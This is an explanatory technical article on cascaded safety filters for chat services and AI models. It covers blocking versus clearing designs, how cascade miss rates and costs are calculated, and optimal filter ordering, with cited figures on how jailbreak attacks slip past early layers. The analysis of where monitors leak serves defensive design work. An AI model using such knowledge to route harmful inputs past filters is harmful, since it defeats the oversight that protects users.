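# Cascaded classifiers for safety filtering: processing cost and miss rates

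## What a filter cascade is and how its cost and errors are counted

A filter cascade is a sequence of classifiers in which each one processes only the inputs that earlier ones have not settled. Operators of online services build cascades so that they can screen all their traffic without running an expensive check on every item. For example, a chat service that must screen a million messages a day might have three filters: a list of forbidden words, a small trained classifier, and a large language model instructed to judge whether a message is harmful. The word list costs almost nothing to run but makes crude mistakes. The language model can consider a phrase in context, but a million extra model calls a day would be expensive, so the service would like most messages to stop at the cheap filters. The savings and the number of harmful messages that get through depend on what the service does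 with a cheap filter's result, and the two basic policies for this have nearly opposite consequences.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Each classifier in the sequence is called a *layer*. A layer usually computes a *score*, a number that rises with the estimated chance of harm, and flags the input if the score reaches a *threshold*. A word list is an exception because it only checks whether a message contains a listed word. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful inputs that a filter allows, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags or blocks. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate.

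Operators can set a filter's threshold by choosing either how many harmless examples it flags or how many harmful ones it catches. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of harmless examples, which should give a false-alarm rate of about 5%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. In one two-layer version, the researchers set the layer that uses more compute to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, and set the other layer to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

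The *base rate* is the share of all traffic that is harmful. It is usually small, so published error rates are easy to misread when papers use different denominators. If 1,000 of the million daily messages are harmful and the filters allow 271 of them, the miss rate is 27.1%, but the share of all traffic that is both harmful and allowed is 0.027%. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) divide by all turns of conversation to calculate both "Harmful Exposure", their rate of harmful responses shown to users, and their end-to-end false positive rate. The 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues give for their final system is also a share of all production traffic.

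One type of layer is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. In its simplest form, it takes a weighted sum of those activations and converts the sum to a probability. The model has to compute the activations anyway to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. On Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that handles images and text, Zhang and colleagues timed a probe at 0.234 milliseconds per request. A separate pass through the model with a safety prompt took 95.82 milliseconds, about 409 times as long.

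### Blocking, clearing and handing on

In a *blocking cascade*, each layer can block an input or pass it on, and the service allows a message that passes every layer. A *survivor* is an input that reaches the next layer, which here means a message that no layer has yet blocked. A harmful message has to get past the word list, the classifier and the language model, so a later layer can correct an earlier layer's miss, but not its false alarm. For example, if the word list blocks a nurse's question about overdoses, the language model never receives it.

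In a *clearing cascade*, by contrast, each layer can clear an input as harmless and passes on only the inputs it flags. The service blocks a message only if every layer flags it. A false alarm by the word list does little harm, since the classifier or the language model can still clear the nurse's message. But a harmful message that contains no listed word gets through immediately, however good the language model is.

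Medical statisticians have long known the same two designs from sequences of diagnostic tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls them "believe the positive", where any positive test settles the diagnosis, and "believe the negative", where every test must be positive. It also describes the second rule's weak point, which is that sick patients missed by an insensitive first test never get the better one.

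The design therefore affects where the thresholds should be set. Anthropic's system is a clearing cascade, and Cunningham and colleagues explain that many false positives are acceptable in the first layer because the system escalates flagged exchanges for a closer look instead of refusing them immediately. In their version without probes, the *escalation rate*, the share of traffic sent on to the more compute-intensive layer, was about 10%. In a blocking cascade, a first layer that flagged the same share would refuse about 10% of messages.

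Many systems combine the two designs by using two thresholds, so that a layer can clear an input, block it, or pass it to the next layer. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (Liskowski, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds in a commercial database that filters rows of text with language models. A model that needs less compute rejects rows that score below the lower threshold, accepts those at or above the upper one, and passes the rest to a model that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) puts a probe before a prompted language model, and two thresholds determine how much traffic reaches the language model.

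When a layer can block, allow or escalate an input, it can make a false alarm or a miss final, so the design's safety depends on how reliable the layer's confidence is. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline in which a layer blocks if its score exceeds 0.65, allows if the score is below 0.35, and otherwise escalates. They tested it on 3,196 attacks from sources not used to train the classifiers. The small middle classifier, which uses word frequencies, labelled 2,307 of them (72%) benign. The paper describes all of these as having bypassed the final layer, but it also credits that layer with recovering 397 of them, so the number missed must be nearer 1,910, or 60%. The final model caught 97.5% of the attacks when run alone on the same test set, but in the pipeline it never received most of them.

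### Error rates when layers err independently

Layer $i$ has miss rate $m_i$ and false-alarm rate $f_i$. We assume that the layers err independently. The chance that the classifier misses a harmful input is then the same whether or not the word list missed it, and likewise for false alarms on harmless inputs.

A blocking cascade misses a harmful input only if every layer misses it, so the miss rates multiply. A harmless input escapes blocking only if every layer leaves it alone, which happens with probability $(1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n)$. Hence

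$$M_{\text{block}} = \prod_i m_i, \qquad F_{\text{block}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i).$$

In a clearing cascade a harmful input ends up blocked only if every layer catches it, and a harmless one only if every layer raises a false alarm:

$$M_{\text{clear}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - m_i), \qquad F_{\text{clear}} = \prod_i f_i.$$

Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the same expressions for any number of medical tests.

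Now give all three filters a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. (No real word list is as accurate as a language model; equal rates just keep the arithmetic visible.) The blocking cascade misses $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of harmful messages and wrongly blocks $1 - 0.99^3$, or 2.97%, of harmless ones. The clearing cascade misses $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1%, and wrongly blocks one harmless message in a million. With 1,000 harmful messages in the daily million, that comes to:

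| Arrangement | Harmful messages allowed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 100 | 9,990 |
| Three layers, blocking | 1 | 29,671 |
| Three layers, clearing | 271 | 1 |

Neither cascade is better in general. The blocking cascade stops nearly all harmful messages, but only about one in thirty of the messages it blocks is harmful. The clearing cascade's 27.1% miss rate comes from using thresholds suited to a single filter, and its builders can lower them. If each layer misses 1% of harmful messages and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless ones, the clearing cascade misses 2.97% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, which are the blocking cascade's two error rates swapped. Whether a given word list or classifier can reach a 1% miss rate with a 10% false alarm rate has to be measured.

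For three exits the bookkeeping is longer. Let $a_i$ be the share of harmful inputs that layer $i$ clears and $u_i$ the share that it hands on. With three layers, the last of which has to decide, the miss rate under independence is

$$M = a_1 + u_1 a_2 + u_1 u_2 m_3.$$

Each term counts the harmful inputs missed at one layer. If the early layers never clear anything, the first two terms are zero and only the blocking product remains. In an invented two-layer example, a small classifier clears 2% of harmful messages, blocks 78% and passes the other 20% to a language model, which misses a tenth of them. The total miss rate is 4%, with 2% from each layer. A perfect language model would only reduce it to 2%, because the messages cleared by the classifier never reach the language model.

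Independence is a strong assumption, and it understates the miss rate of a blocking cascade when the layers tend to miss the same inputs, because the joint miss rate is then higher than the product of the individual rates. Zhang and colleagues avoid the assumption by counting, on real data, the share of inputs that both layers flag or that at least one flags. In one of their tests, on a benchmark of photographs paired with requests, a probe on the small model SmolVLM2 caught 88.9% of the harmful pairs and flagged 2.6% of the harmless ones. They added a second probe that reads a separate safety-prompted pass and caught only 35.0% on its own. With both flags required, the cascade caught 29.9% and raised no false alarms. Multiplying the two catch rates gives 31.1%, so independence was a fair approximation here. The second probe needed more processing but was the weaker of the two, and the clearing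 cascade missed every harmful pair that this probe missed. The 88.9% is too high because the same photographs occurred in training and test data, but the drop is still informative.

### The expected cost

Let $c_k$ be the cost of running layer $k$ on one input, and let $p_j$ be the *pass probability* of layer $j$, the share of its inputs that go on to the next layer. The expected cost per input, as Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, state it, is

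$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_{k} c_k \prod_{j<k} p_j = c_1 + p_1 c_2 + p_1 p_2 c_3 + \dots$$

Every message goes through the word list, so the average processing cost per message includes all of $c_1$. A fraction $p_1$ of messages continues to the classifier, which adds $p_1 c_2$ to the average. A fraction $p_1 p_2$ continues to the language model, which adds $p_1 p_2 c_3$. A layer with a high processing cost can add little to the average if only a small fraction of messages reaches it.

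The design largely decides how small that product can get. With base rate $b$, a layer with miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$ that sits first in the sequence has pass probability

$$p_{\text{block}} = b\,m + (1-b)(1-f), \qquad p_{\text{clear}} = b(1-m) + (1-b)f.$$

In the running example $b$ is 0.1%, so a blocking layer passes on 98.9% of traffic and a clearing layer passes on 1.1%. Suppose the word list costs 1 unit per message, the classifier 10 and the language model 1,000. These figures are invented but not unrealistic, since Majhi and colleagues put a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model at 80 times the cost of their cheapest classifier. The blocking cascade then costs about 990 units per message, almost as much as the 1,000 for running the language model on everything, while the clearing cascade costs about 2.

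When harm is rare, a blocking cascade adds protection but saves almost no money, because the only inputs that skip its expensive layer are those it has already blocked, and a usable service cannot block very many. Almost all of the saving has to come from clearing inputs early, which also causes the irreversible misses. Böttcher and colleagues calculate, for two tests, the base rate at which blocking early starts to need fewer second checks than clearing early. With the error rates used here, clearing needs fewer as long as less than about 55% of the traffic is harmful.

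Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier cascade implementation accidentally combined the favorable parts of the two designs in its accounting. It counted the second layer's processing only for inputs the first layer flagged, as in a clearing cascade, but counted a detection whenever either layer raised a flag, as in a blocking cascade. No cascade can work this way, because a second layer that runs only on flagged inputs cannot catch harmful inputs that the first layer missed.

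The cost formula holds exactly if each $p_j$ is measured on the inputs that layer $j$ actually receives and the cost of running a layer does not vary from one input to the next. The choice of inputs matters for safety filters because a useful first layer raises the proportion of harmful messages reaching the second. In the clearing example, the word list flags 10,890 messages, of which 900 are harmful, so the base rate rises from 0.1% to 8.3%. The classifier then passes on 8.4% of these messages, compared with the 1.1% it would pass on from raw traffic, and about 910 reach the language model. Paranjape and colleagues assume that the filters' outcomes are independent across all traffic, which would predict only 119. Useful classifiers can't meet that assumption, but the error formulas require only that the layers err independently *given* that a message is harmful or harmless, as they do in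 this example.

Processing cost varies between messages because long ones take more processing than short ones. *CascadeFilter* (2026), which covers a three-layer cascade for searching documents, adds up the cost record by record instead of using averages. The total is the first layer's cost for every record, plus the second layer's cost for each record the first passes on, plus the final model's cost for each record both layers pass on. This calculation requires no assumption about independence, but it does require the data.

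### Why order changes the cost and not the errors

Suppose each layer would return the same verdict on a given message wherever it stood in the sequence. A blocking cascade blocks the message if at least one layer flags it, and a clearing cascade blocks it only if all of them do. Neither condition depends on order, so rearranging the layers changes neither the outcome for any message nor the error rates. This holds whether or not the layers' verdicts are independent. Liskowski and colleagues rely on it when their database reorders filters row by row. Böttcher and colleagues likewise observe that running medical tests one at a time gives the same sensitivity and specificity as running them all at once, with fewer tests.

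The bill, on the other hand, can change enormously. Put the language model first in the clearing cascade above and the same 271 harmful messages get through, at a cost of about 1,000 units per message instead of 2. (The cheapest order is not always cheapest-first; it depends on the ratio of a layer's cost to the share of inputs it settles.)

In a three-exit cascade, the order of the layers affects errors even with fixed verdicts, whenever two layers can reach confident but opposite verdicts on the same message. For example, if the word list would block a message and the classifier would confidently clear it, the outcome depends on which runs first.

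The fixed-verdict assumption fails if a layer changes the input. Hu and colleagues study a system that sends a flagged response to a language model for rewriting, screens the rewrite with the same filter, and blocks it if the filter still flags it. Filters before and after the rewriter judge different texts, so moving a filter from one side of the rewriter to the other can turn a block into an allowed message. The chat model has a similar effect when it declines a dangerous request, because a harmful prompt then produces a harmless response. In both of their test settings, screening only the responses gave users more safe and relevant answers than screening the prompts. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the model safely handling prompts that an input filter would have blocked.

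Training can also break the assumption. If engineers fit a layer only to inputs that earlier layers pass, as in the Viola–Jones face detector of 2001, its weights and threshold depend on those earlier layers. Swapping two such layers means either retraining them, which changes their verdicts, or running each on a mix of inputs it was not fitted to.

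## Proofs and simulations about cost: which filter should run first

If each layer gives the same verdict regardless of its position, the order of layers in a blocking or clearing cascade affects only processing cost. If the layers' verdicts are also independent of one another across all traffic, the cost is lowest when the layers run in increasing order of $c/(1-p)$, where $c$ is a layer's cost and $1-p$ is the share of its inputs that it settles.

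The ratio $c/(1-p)$ is the average cost of settling one input. A layer that settles a fifth of what it receives has to process five inputs for each one it settles, so it costs $5c$ per settled input. Three filters with invented figures show how the rule differs from two more obvious ones, which are to start with the cheapest filter or with the one that settles the most:

| Filter | Cost $c$ | Pass probability $p$ | $c/(1-p)$ |
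|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 1 | 0.98 | 50 |
| Small classifier | 3 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Language model | 20 | 0.2 | 25 |

Ordering the filters by the ratio puts the classifier first, the language model second and the word list last. The expected cost per input is then $3 + 0.4 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 11.08$. Running the filters from lowest to highest cost gives $1 + 0.98 \times 3 + 0.98 \times 0.4 \times 20 = 11.78$, or 6% more. Running the most selective filter first gives $20 + 0.2 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 20.68$, because every input then goes through the language model.

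### Why the rule is optimal

The proof compares neighbours. Take any order in which layer A stands directly before layer B, and let $S$ be the share of traffic that reaches the pair. Swapping the two leaves the cost of all earlier layers alone. It also leaves the cost of all later layers alone, because a share $S p_A p_B$ comes out of the pair either way. Only the pair's own cost can change, from $S(c_A + p_A c_B)$ to $S(c_B + p_B c_A)$. Having A first is at least as cheap if

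$$c_A + p_A c_B \le c_B + p_B c_A \iff c_A(1-p_B) \le c_B(1-p_A) \iff \frac{c_A}{1-p_A} \le \frac{c_B}{1-p_B}.$$

Any order that does not follow the ratios has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round. Swapping that pair never raises the cost, and repeated swaps eventually sort the whole list. The sorted order therefore costs no more than whatever order one started from. (A layer that settles nothing has an infinite ratio and goes last.)

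The proof assumes independence so that it can use the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ whatever ran before the pair. Nothing runs before the pair in a two-layer cascade, so correlation can make the rule fail only when there are three or more layers. With two layers, the processing cost is $c_A + p_A c_B$ if A runs first and $c_B + p_B c_A$ if B does, however strongly the two verdicts are correlated.

Operators can also use the ratio to check whether adding a layer lowers the total cost. Putting a layer in front of a cascade with expected cost $D$ changes the total from $D$ to $c + pD$, which is lower only if $c/(1-p) < D$. In the example, the classifier and the language model cost 11 per input without the word list, whose ratio is 50. The word list raises the total cost in any position, though by only 0.08 if it runs last. A service might still want it for its effect on errors. By contrast, the probe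 that Zhang and colleagues timed took about 1/409 as long as a separate safety-prompted pass through the model, so running it before such a pass saves time if it settles more than about 0.24% of requests.

*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews two decades of research on how to order tests and gives a rule for two cases. If one negative result settles an input, as in a clearing cascade, the tests should run in increasing order of cost divided by the probability of a negative. If one positive result settles it, as in a blocking cascade, the divisor is the probability of a positive. The same two filters may therefore need to run in opposite orders in the two designs. Suppose filter A has a cost of 1 and flags 1% of traffic, while filter B has a cost of 5 and flags 10%. In a blocking cascade their ratios are 100 and 50, so B should run first. In a clearing cascade they are about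 1.0 and 5.6, so A should run first.

A service could also block an input when at least $k$ of its $n$ layers flag it. This case has an efficient exact solution too. One lists the $k$ layers that are cheapest per flag and the $n-k+1$ that are cheapest per clearance. The two lists always share at least one layer, and a shared one runs next. (Ünlüyurt's review prints the two lists the other way round, which contradicts its own rules for $k=1$ and $k=n$.)

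### The rule's history

The swapping argument is much older than machine-learning filters. In a 1956 paper on production scheduling, W. E. Smith considered a single machine and a queue of jobs, each with a processing time and a weight for how much its delay matters. Running the jobs in increasing order of time divided by weight minimises the weighted sum of their completion times. In a cascade, a layer's processing cost corresponds to the processing time, and the share of inputs it settles corresponds to the weight.

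*Approximation Algorithms and LP Relaxations for Scheduling Problems* (2020) shows that ordering filters is also exactly equivalent to a scheduling problem when the filters are correlated. Each filter becomes a job that takes time, and each input becomes a job that takes no time but can't finish until a filter that can reject it has finished. The filter order that takes the least processing time on average is then the schedule with the smallest weighted sum of completion times.

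Engineers studied how to order tests for faults in complicated equipment at about the same time as Smith. Firstman and Gluss (1959), in *Optimum search routines for automatic fault location*, derived search rules for automatic test equipment that looked first for the faulty module and then for the faulty component inside it. *An Optimum Policy for Detecting a Fault in a Complex System* added penalty costs, which in one of its two models apply whenever the search moves from one module to another. Kadane and Simon, in *Optimal Detection Search*, proved a theorem that characterises the lowest-cost search under any constraints that require some tests to finish before others can run. A chat service has such a constraint, since a filter on responses can't run until there is a response.

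The same problem arises in databases when a query imposes several conditions on each row. Alyoubi, Helmer and Wood (2015), in *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule*, describe the standard solution, which is to give each condition the rank $(p-1)/c$ and test the conditions in increasing order of rank. This rank is the negative reciprocal of $c/(1-p)$, so it produces the same order. *Algorithms for distributional and adversarial pipelined filter ordering problems* lists other names for this family of problems, including "learning with attribute costs" and "satisficing search", which helps to explain why people keep rediscovering the result. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2013) already described the version in which a single positive result decides the outcome as well known.

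Paranjape and colleagues, who work at Meta, proved the theorem again in 2026 for ranking systems, fraud detection and cascades of machine-learning models. They acknowledge that Smith's rule is closely related, but their four references include none of the database or fault-testing papers that already contained the theorem. The new part of their paper is a simulation.

### What the 2026 simulation can show

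Paranjape and colleagues compared three ways of ordering filters: by cost $c$, by pass probability $p$, and by $c/(1-p)$. They ran 500 simulations, each sending a million items through 50 randomly drawn filters with costs between 1 and 100 and pass probabilities between 0.4 and 1.0. Ordering by $c/(1-p)$ gave the lowest processing cost in every run. Ordering by cost alone was consistently worse but fairly stable, while ordering by pass probability alone varied a great deal and occasionally led to extremely high processing costs.

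The first of these findings is more a check on the code than evidence about filters. The simulated filters were independent, and the theorem already guarantees that no other order has a lower expected cost for independent filters. With a million items per run, chance is unlikely to change that result. The simulation could have measured how much money the better order saves, but the paper gives no percentage.

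Theory helps explain the difference between the two simpler rules, sorting by cost and sorting by pass probability. According to the 2013 paper on Boolean function evaluation, running $n$ tests in increasing order of cost never costs more than $n$ times as much as the best strategy, even if the tests are correlated. Any strategy has to run some set of tests to settle a given input. Sorting by cost settles that input by the time it has run every test that costs no more than the most costly one in the set. That is at most $n$ tests, so their total cost is at most $n$ times that of the set. Sorting by pass probability has no such limit. If a filter that costs 1,000 settles 99.1% of inputs and a filter that costs 1 settles 99%, this rule runs the more costly filter first, and the average cost per input is about 1,000 instead of 11.

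The simulated filters also rejected a far larger share of their input than most blocking layers in a safety system do. Their pass probabilities were spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.0, so they rejected 30% on average. Only about one filter in sixty would let through 99% or more, as a usable blocking layer must.

The rule also requires the pass probabilities to be known and stable, and in practice they drift. Alyoubi and colleagues studied the case where each probability is known only to lie within an interval. They looked for the order that minimizes the maximum regret, which is the extra processing cost compared with the best order for the true values. Finding this order is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in manageable time as the number of filters grows.

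In one of their examples, a query searched a collection of emails from the company Enron for three strings. The order based on the intervals' midpoints had a maximum regret 44% higher than the lowest achievable, but if the three tests take the same amount of processing, the intervals imply that this order wastes at most about 0.04 tests per email.

### Correlated filters and the greedy rule

Layers trained on similar data tend to settle the same inputs, which makes a layer's overall pass probability a poor predictor of how many inputs it will settle later in the cascade. Suppose inputs 1–100 go through three filters that each cost 1 per input. Filter A rejects inputs 1–50, B rejects 1–49 and C rejects 51–70. Since the costs are equal, the $c/(1-p)$ rule sorts the filters by overall rejection rate and gives the order A, B, C. A tests 100 inputs and leaves 50. B tests those 50 and rejects none,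 because A has already removed every input B would reject. C then tests the same 50, for a total of 200 tests.

Choosing each filter by how many of the remaining inputs it rejects still puts A first. Of the 50 inputs that pass A, C would reject 20 and B none, so C goes second and leaves 30 for B. The total falls to 180 tests. Multiplying the pass probabilities would have ranked the two orders the other way, with 175.5 expected tests for A, B, C and 190 for A, C, B.

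The loss from sorting filters by overall rejection rate grows with the number of near-copies. *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with $n$ filters, of which $n-1$ are identical and reject 51% of inputs. The remaining filter rejects the other 49%. Sorting by overall rejection rate puts that filter last and needs $0.49n + 0.51$ tests per input on average, or 5.41 with ten filters. Running it second needs 1.49, regardless of $n$.

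The general version of the second method is the *greedy rule*, which at each step runs the filter that rejects the largest share of the remaining inputs per unit of cost. It is not always optimal. *Approximating Min-sum Set Cover* (Feige, Lovász and Tetali, 2002) describes a small case that, translated to filtering, has eleven inputs. One filter rejects four of them. Four other filters each reject one of those four and one other input, and three more filters each reject one of the last three inputs. The greedy rule starts with the filter that rejects four and needs 39 tests in total, whereas starting with the four overlapping filters needs 38.

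Feige and colleagues also proved that greedy's total cost is at most four times that of the best order, a result they note was implicit in earlier work on graph colouring. Their proof can be put in terms of filters. Assume that running any filter on one input has a cost of 1 and that every input is rejected by at least one filter. Let $R_i$ be the number of inputs left before greedy's $i$-th step and $X_i$ the number it rejects in that step. Greedy's total cost is then $\sum_i R_i$. Assign each input rejected in step $i$ a share of $R_i/X_i$, so that the shares of all the inputs add up to this total.

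Greedy took the best filter available, so no filter can reject more than $X_i$ of those $R_i$ inputs. After $R_i/(2X_i)$ steps, which is half the price, any order therefore still has at least half of them left. The best order can be drawn as a histogram with one column per input, each as high as the step in which that input is rejected. Greedy's prices form a second histogram. The second histogram fits inside the first when its height and width are both halved, so its area is at most four times the area of the first.

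*The pipelined set cover problem* (Munagala, Babu and colleagues, 2005) formulated the version with unequal costs to model the ordering of possibly correlated conditions in a database query. The factor of 4 holds there too. Feige and colleagues showed that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to find an order within a factor of $4-\varepsilon$ of the best in every case.

Researchers have since proved the factor of 4 for related problems. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025) proves it for a search in which each box has an opening cost and the contents are correlated, where the best earlier guarantee was 4.43. *Quit When You Can* (2018) orders the models of an ensemble, which combines many models' outputs into one score, and stops as soon as it can decide positive or negative. Its guarantee holds only in certain cases, roughly those where little is lost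 by assuming that a model can settle no more examples late in the sequence than it could if it ran first.

These worst cases matter little for a system with only a few layers. Babu and colleagues point out that the bound is 2.35 for 20 filters and approaches 4 only as the number of filters grows without limit. Inputs that no filter rejects take the same amount of processing in every order, which brings the ratio closer to 1. Three layers have only six possible orders, and running all three layers on one sample of traffic shows how much processing each order takes.

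The greedy rule is more useful where there are many filters or the traffic keeps changing. Babu and colleagues built a system that reorders its filters while it runs. It also runs the remaining filters on a small sample of rejected inputs to track which filters reject the same inputs. This monitoring took just over 1% of the running time with three filters and a 1% sample, and about 15% with eight filters and a 5% sample. The experiments used synthetic filters in groups, and filters within a group agreed on 80% of inputs. The adaptive greedy method usually found the best order. A version that treated the filters as independent almost always chose an order that needed more processing, although the difference was small when the filters passed nearly all inputs.

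### Correlation that saves money: the virtual-screening study

Correlation wasted tests in those examples because several filters did the same work. It can also reduce processing, if the scores of a layer that needs little processing predict those of a layer that needs more. Woo, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines*, simulated a search for useful molecules with four models that needed 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of processing per molecule. Each model discards the molecules that score below its threshold, as each layer of a clearing cascade clears messages. Of the 100,000 molecules, 100 met the final model's criterion, the same 0.1% base rate as in the chat-service example.

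Running the most computationally demanding model on every molecule finds all 100 good ones at a processing cost of 100 million. Woo and colleagues drew the four scores from a joint normal distribution and used it to choose thresholds that balanced processing cost against lost molecules. With a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring models, the cascades found 94 to 99 of the 100 molecules and cut the processing cost per molecule found by 76% to 87%. At a correlation of 0.5, they found 89 to 96 and cut it by 36% to 55%. When the earlier scores are less correlated with the final one, more molecules have to go through the most demanding model to avoid losing good ones.

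The study also reran the four-model cascade with the first three models in every possible order. Total costs, in millions, were:

| Order of the first three models, by cost | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 100 | 14.1 | 50.3 |
| 10, 1, 100 | 14.3 | 50.4 |
| 10, 100, 1 | 14.3 | 50.4 |
| 1, 100, 10 | 15.9 | 52.7 |
| 100, 1, 10 | 20.6 | 53.2 |
| 100, 10, 1 | 20.6 | 53.2 |

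All six orders found 99 molecules at the higher correlation and 96 at the lower one. The worst order used 45% more computation than the best at the higher correlation, but only 6% more at the lower one, where the final model uses so much computation that the order of the others barely affects the total. Woo and colleagues chose new thresholds for each order, so the differences are not due to order alone.

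Leaving out the model that needed the least compute reduced the total to 13.1 million at a correlation of 0.8, and the cascade found 98 molecules instead of 99. As with the word list, a layer can be not worth running even if it takes little compute.

Setting the thresholds mattered more than choosing the order. A simpler policy passed on the top half of the molecules at each step and cost about 15.6 million at either correlation. It found 98 molecules when the correlation was 0.8 but only 69 when it was 0.5, a drop that an operator could not have detected from the processing cost alone. Even the better results somewhat overstate what to expect in practice, because the simulation used the exact joint distribution of the scores and treated the final model as always right.

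### Why order matters so little when blocking rare harm

Most of this theory is about filters that reject a large share of their inputs, but a usable blocking layer can't do that when harm is rare. Suppose three independent layers use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute per input, and each blocks 1% of what it receives. The best order uses an average of $1 + 0.99 \times 10 + 0.9801 \times 100 = 108.9$ units per input. The reverse order uses 110.9, and running all three on every input uses 111. The best order therefore saves less than 2% compared with the worst.

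Correlation between the layers can change this only slightly. If each layer would block at most 1% of all traffic, the first two together block at most 2%, however much their blocks overlap, so the third still receives at least 98%. The processing cost of every order is therefore between 98% and 100% of the full 111.

The middle layer fails the break-even test because its ratio is $10/0.01 = 1{,}000$, while the layer it spares has a processing cost of only 100. Including it has to be justified by the harmful inputs it catches.

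If the same three layers form a clearing cascade and each passes on 10% of its inputs, the best order costs $1 + 0.1 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 100 = 3$. The reverse order costs about 101, more than 30 times as much. The best order also saves 97% compared with running all three layers on every input.

### Independence given the label

The $c/(1-p)$ rule assumes independence over the mixed traffic, which useful classifiers don't have. Let two layers catch shares $t_1$ and $t_2$ of harmful inputs and raise false alarms on shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of harmless ones, with base rate $b$. Even if they are independent within each group, the probability that both flag a random input exceeds the product of their overall flag rates by

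$$b(1-b)(t_1-f_1)(t_2-f_2).$$

This is positive whenever both layers flag harmful inputs more often than harmless ones.

The rule can then choose the wrong order from the second position on. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a first layer that uses very little compute flags 99% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones, passing on 99 of each. The two remaining layers, B and C, use the same compute per message. B flags 99% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones, while C flags 60% and 20%. On raw traffic B clears 94% of messages and C only 80%, so the rule puts B first. But B clears only 48% of the messages the first layer passes on, because half of them are harmful and B flags nearly all of those. C clears 60%. Running B first takes about 301 runs of the two layers in total, compared with about 277 if C goes first.

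The less accurate layer is the one that saves money here, partly by clearing harmful messages. It would clear the same messages in either position, so the order doesn't change the final errors. To get the order right, an operator has to measure pass probabilities on the messages that reach each position.

The approximation is much better in a blocking cascade, because each layer removes harmful inputs and passes on traffic with an even smaller share of them. With a base rate of 0.1%, a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of inputs that a layer flags falls only from 1.09% in first place to about 1.01% in second. The rule is therefore nearly exact, but choosing the order also saves almost no processing.

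### Latency: running layers one after another or together

Users care about delay as well as processing cost. When layers run one after another, average delay has the same formula as average cost, with running times in place of costs, so the same rule gives the order that minimises delay. Running all the layers at once reduces delay further but loses the cascade's savings in processing cost. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the design.

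In a blocking cascade, a harmless message waits for every layer. Suppose three layers take 1, 10 and 100 milliseconds, and processing is proportional to time. A harmless message waits 111 milliseconds if the layers run in sequence, whatever their order, and 100 if they run in parallel. Running them in parallel uses 111 units of processing per message, compared with an average of 108.9 in sequence. If all three layers took 100 milliseconds, running them in parallel would cut the wait from 300 milliseconds to 100 and increase processing by only 1%. A service with several slow blocking layers therefore saves very little processing by running them in sequence.

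When each layer of the clearing cascade passes on 10% of messages, running the layers in parallel saves little time and takes much more processing. In sequence, 90% of messages leave after 1 millisecond, 9% after 11 and 1% after 111, for an average of 3. In parallel, a message can leave as soon as any layer clears it, which lowers the average to 2.8 milliseconds but raises processing from 3 units per message to 111. If the service can cancel the slower layers once a faster one has cleared the message, processing falls to about 5.7 units, still nearly double the sequential figure.

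Ünlüyurt describes a version of the ordering problem in which tests run in batches, with a fixed charge for each batch and a further charge for each test. The fixed charge could represent the network delay of sending a message to another server. If that delay is longer than a fast layer's running time, sending the message to two fast layers at once can be quicker than waiting for the first layer's answer before trying the second.

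Under heavy load, running the layers in the same order for every message can also cause queues. Suppose two independent layers run on separate machines, and each can process 100 messages a second and passes on half of those it receives. If every message goes to the first machine first, the system handles 100 a second and the second machine is idle half the time. If half of the messages take the reverse route, each machine receives three-quarters of the total traffic, and the system can handle 133 a second with the same verdicts.

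## Proofs about misses: when a harmful input gets past every layer

The expected-cost formula that Paranjape and colleagues minimise contains only processing costs and pass probabilities. By that formula, a filter that rejects 1% of traffic at random is worth exactly as much as one that rejects the most dangerous 1%. To tell the two apart, an operator has to put a price on errors as well. Let $L_m$ be the loss from allowing one harmful input and $L_f$ the loss from wrongly blocking one harmless input, in the same units as processing cost. With base rate $b$, the expected loss per input is

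$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}[C] + b\,L_m M + (1-b)\,L_f F,$$

where $M$ is the miss rate of the whole cascade and $F$ its false-alarm rate. This holds whether or not the layers err independently, because averages add up regardless. It does treat every wrong block as equally costly, which can fail where people review the flags. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models intrusion detectors whose alerts go to analysts with a fixed reviewing capacity. Once those analysts are fully occupied, one more false alarm can displace a real one.

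In a blocking cascade, $M$ is the joint miss rate, so if the word list misses a harmful message and the classifier then blocks it, the only effect of the miss is the classifier's extra processing. A blocking layer with a high miss rate can therefore still be useful, as long as it catches some of what the others miss.

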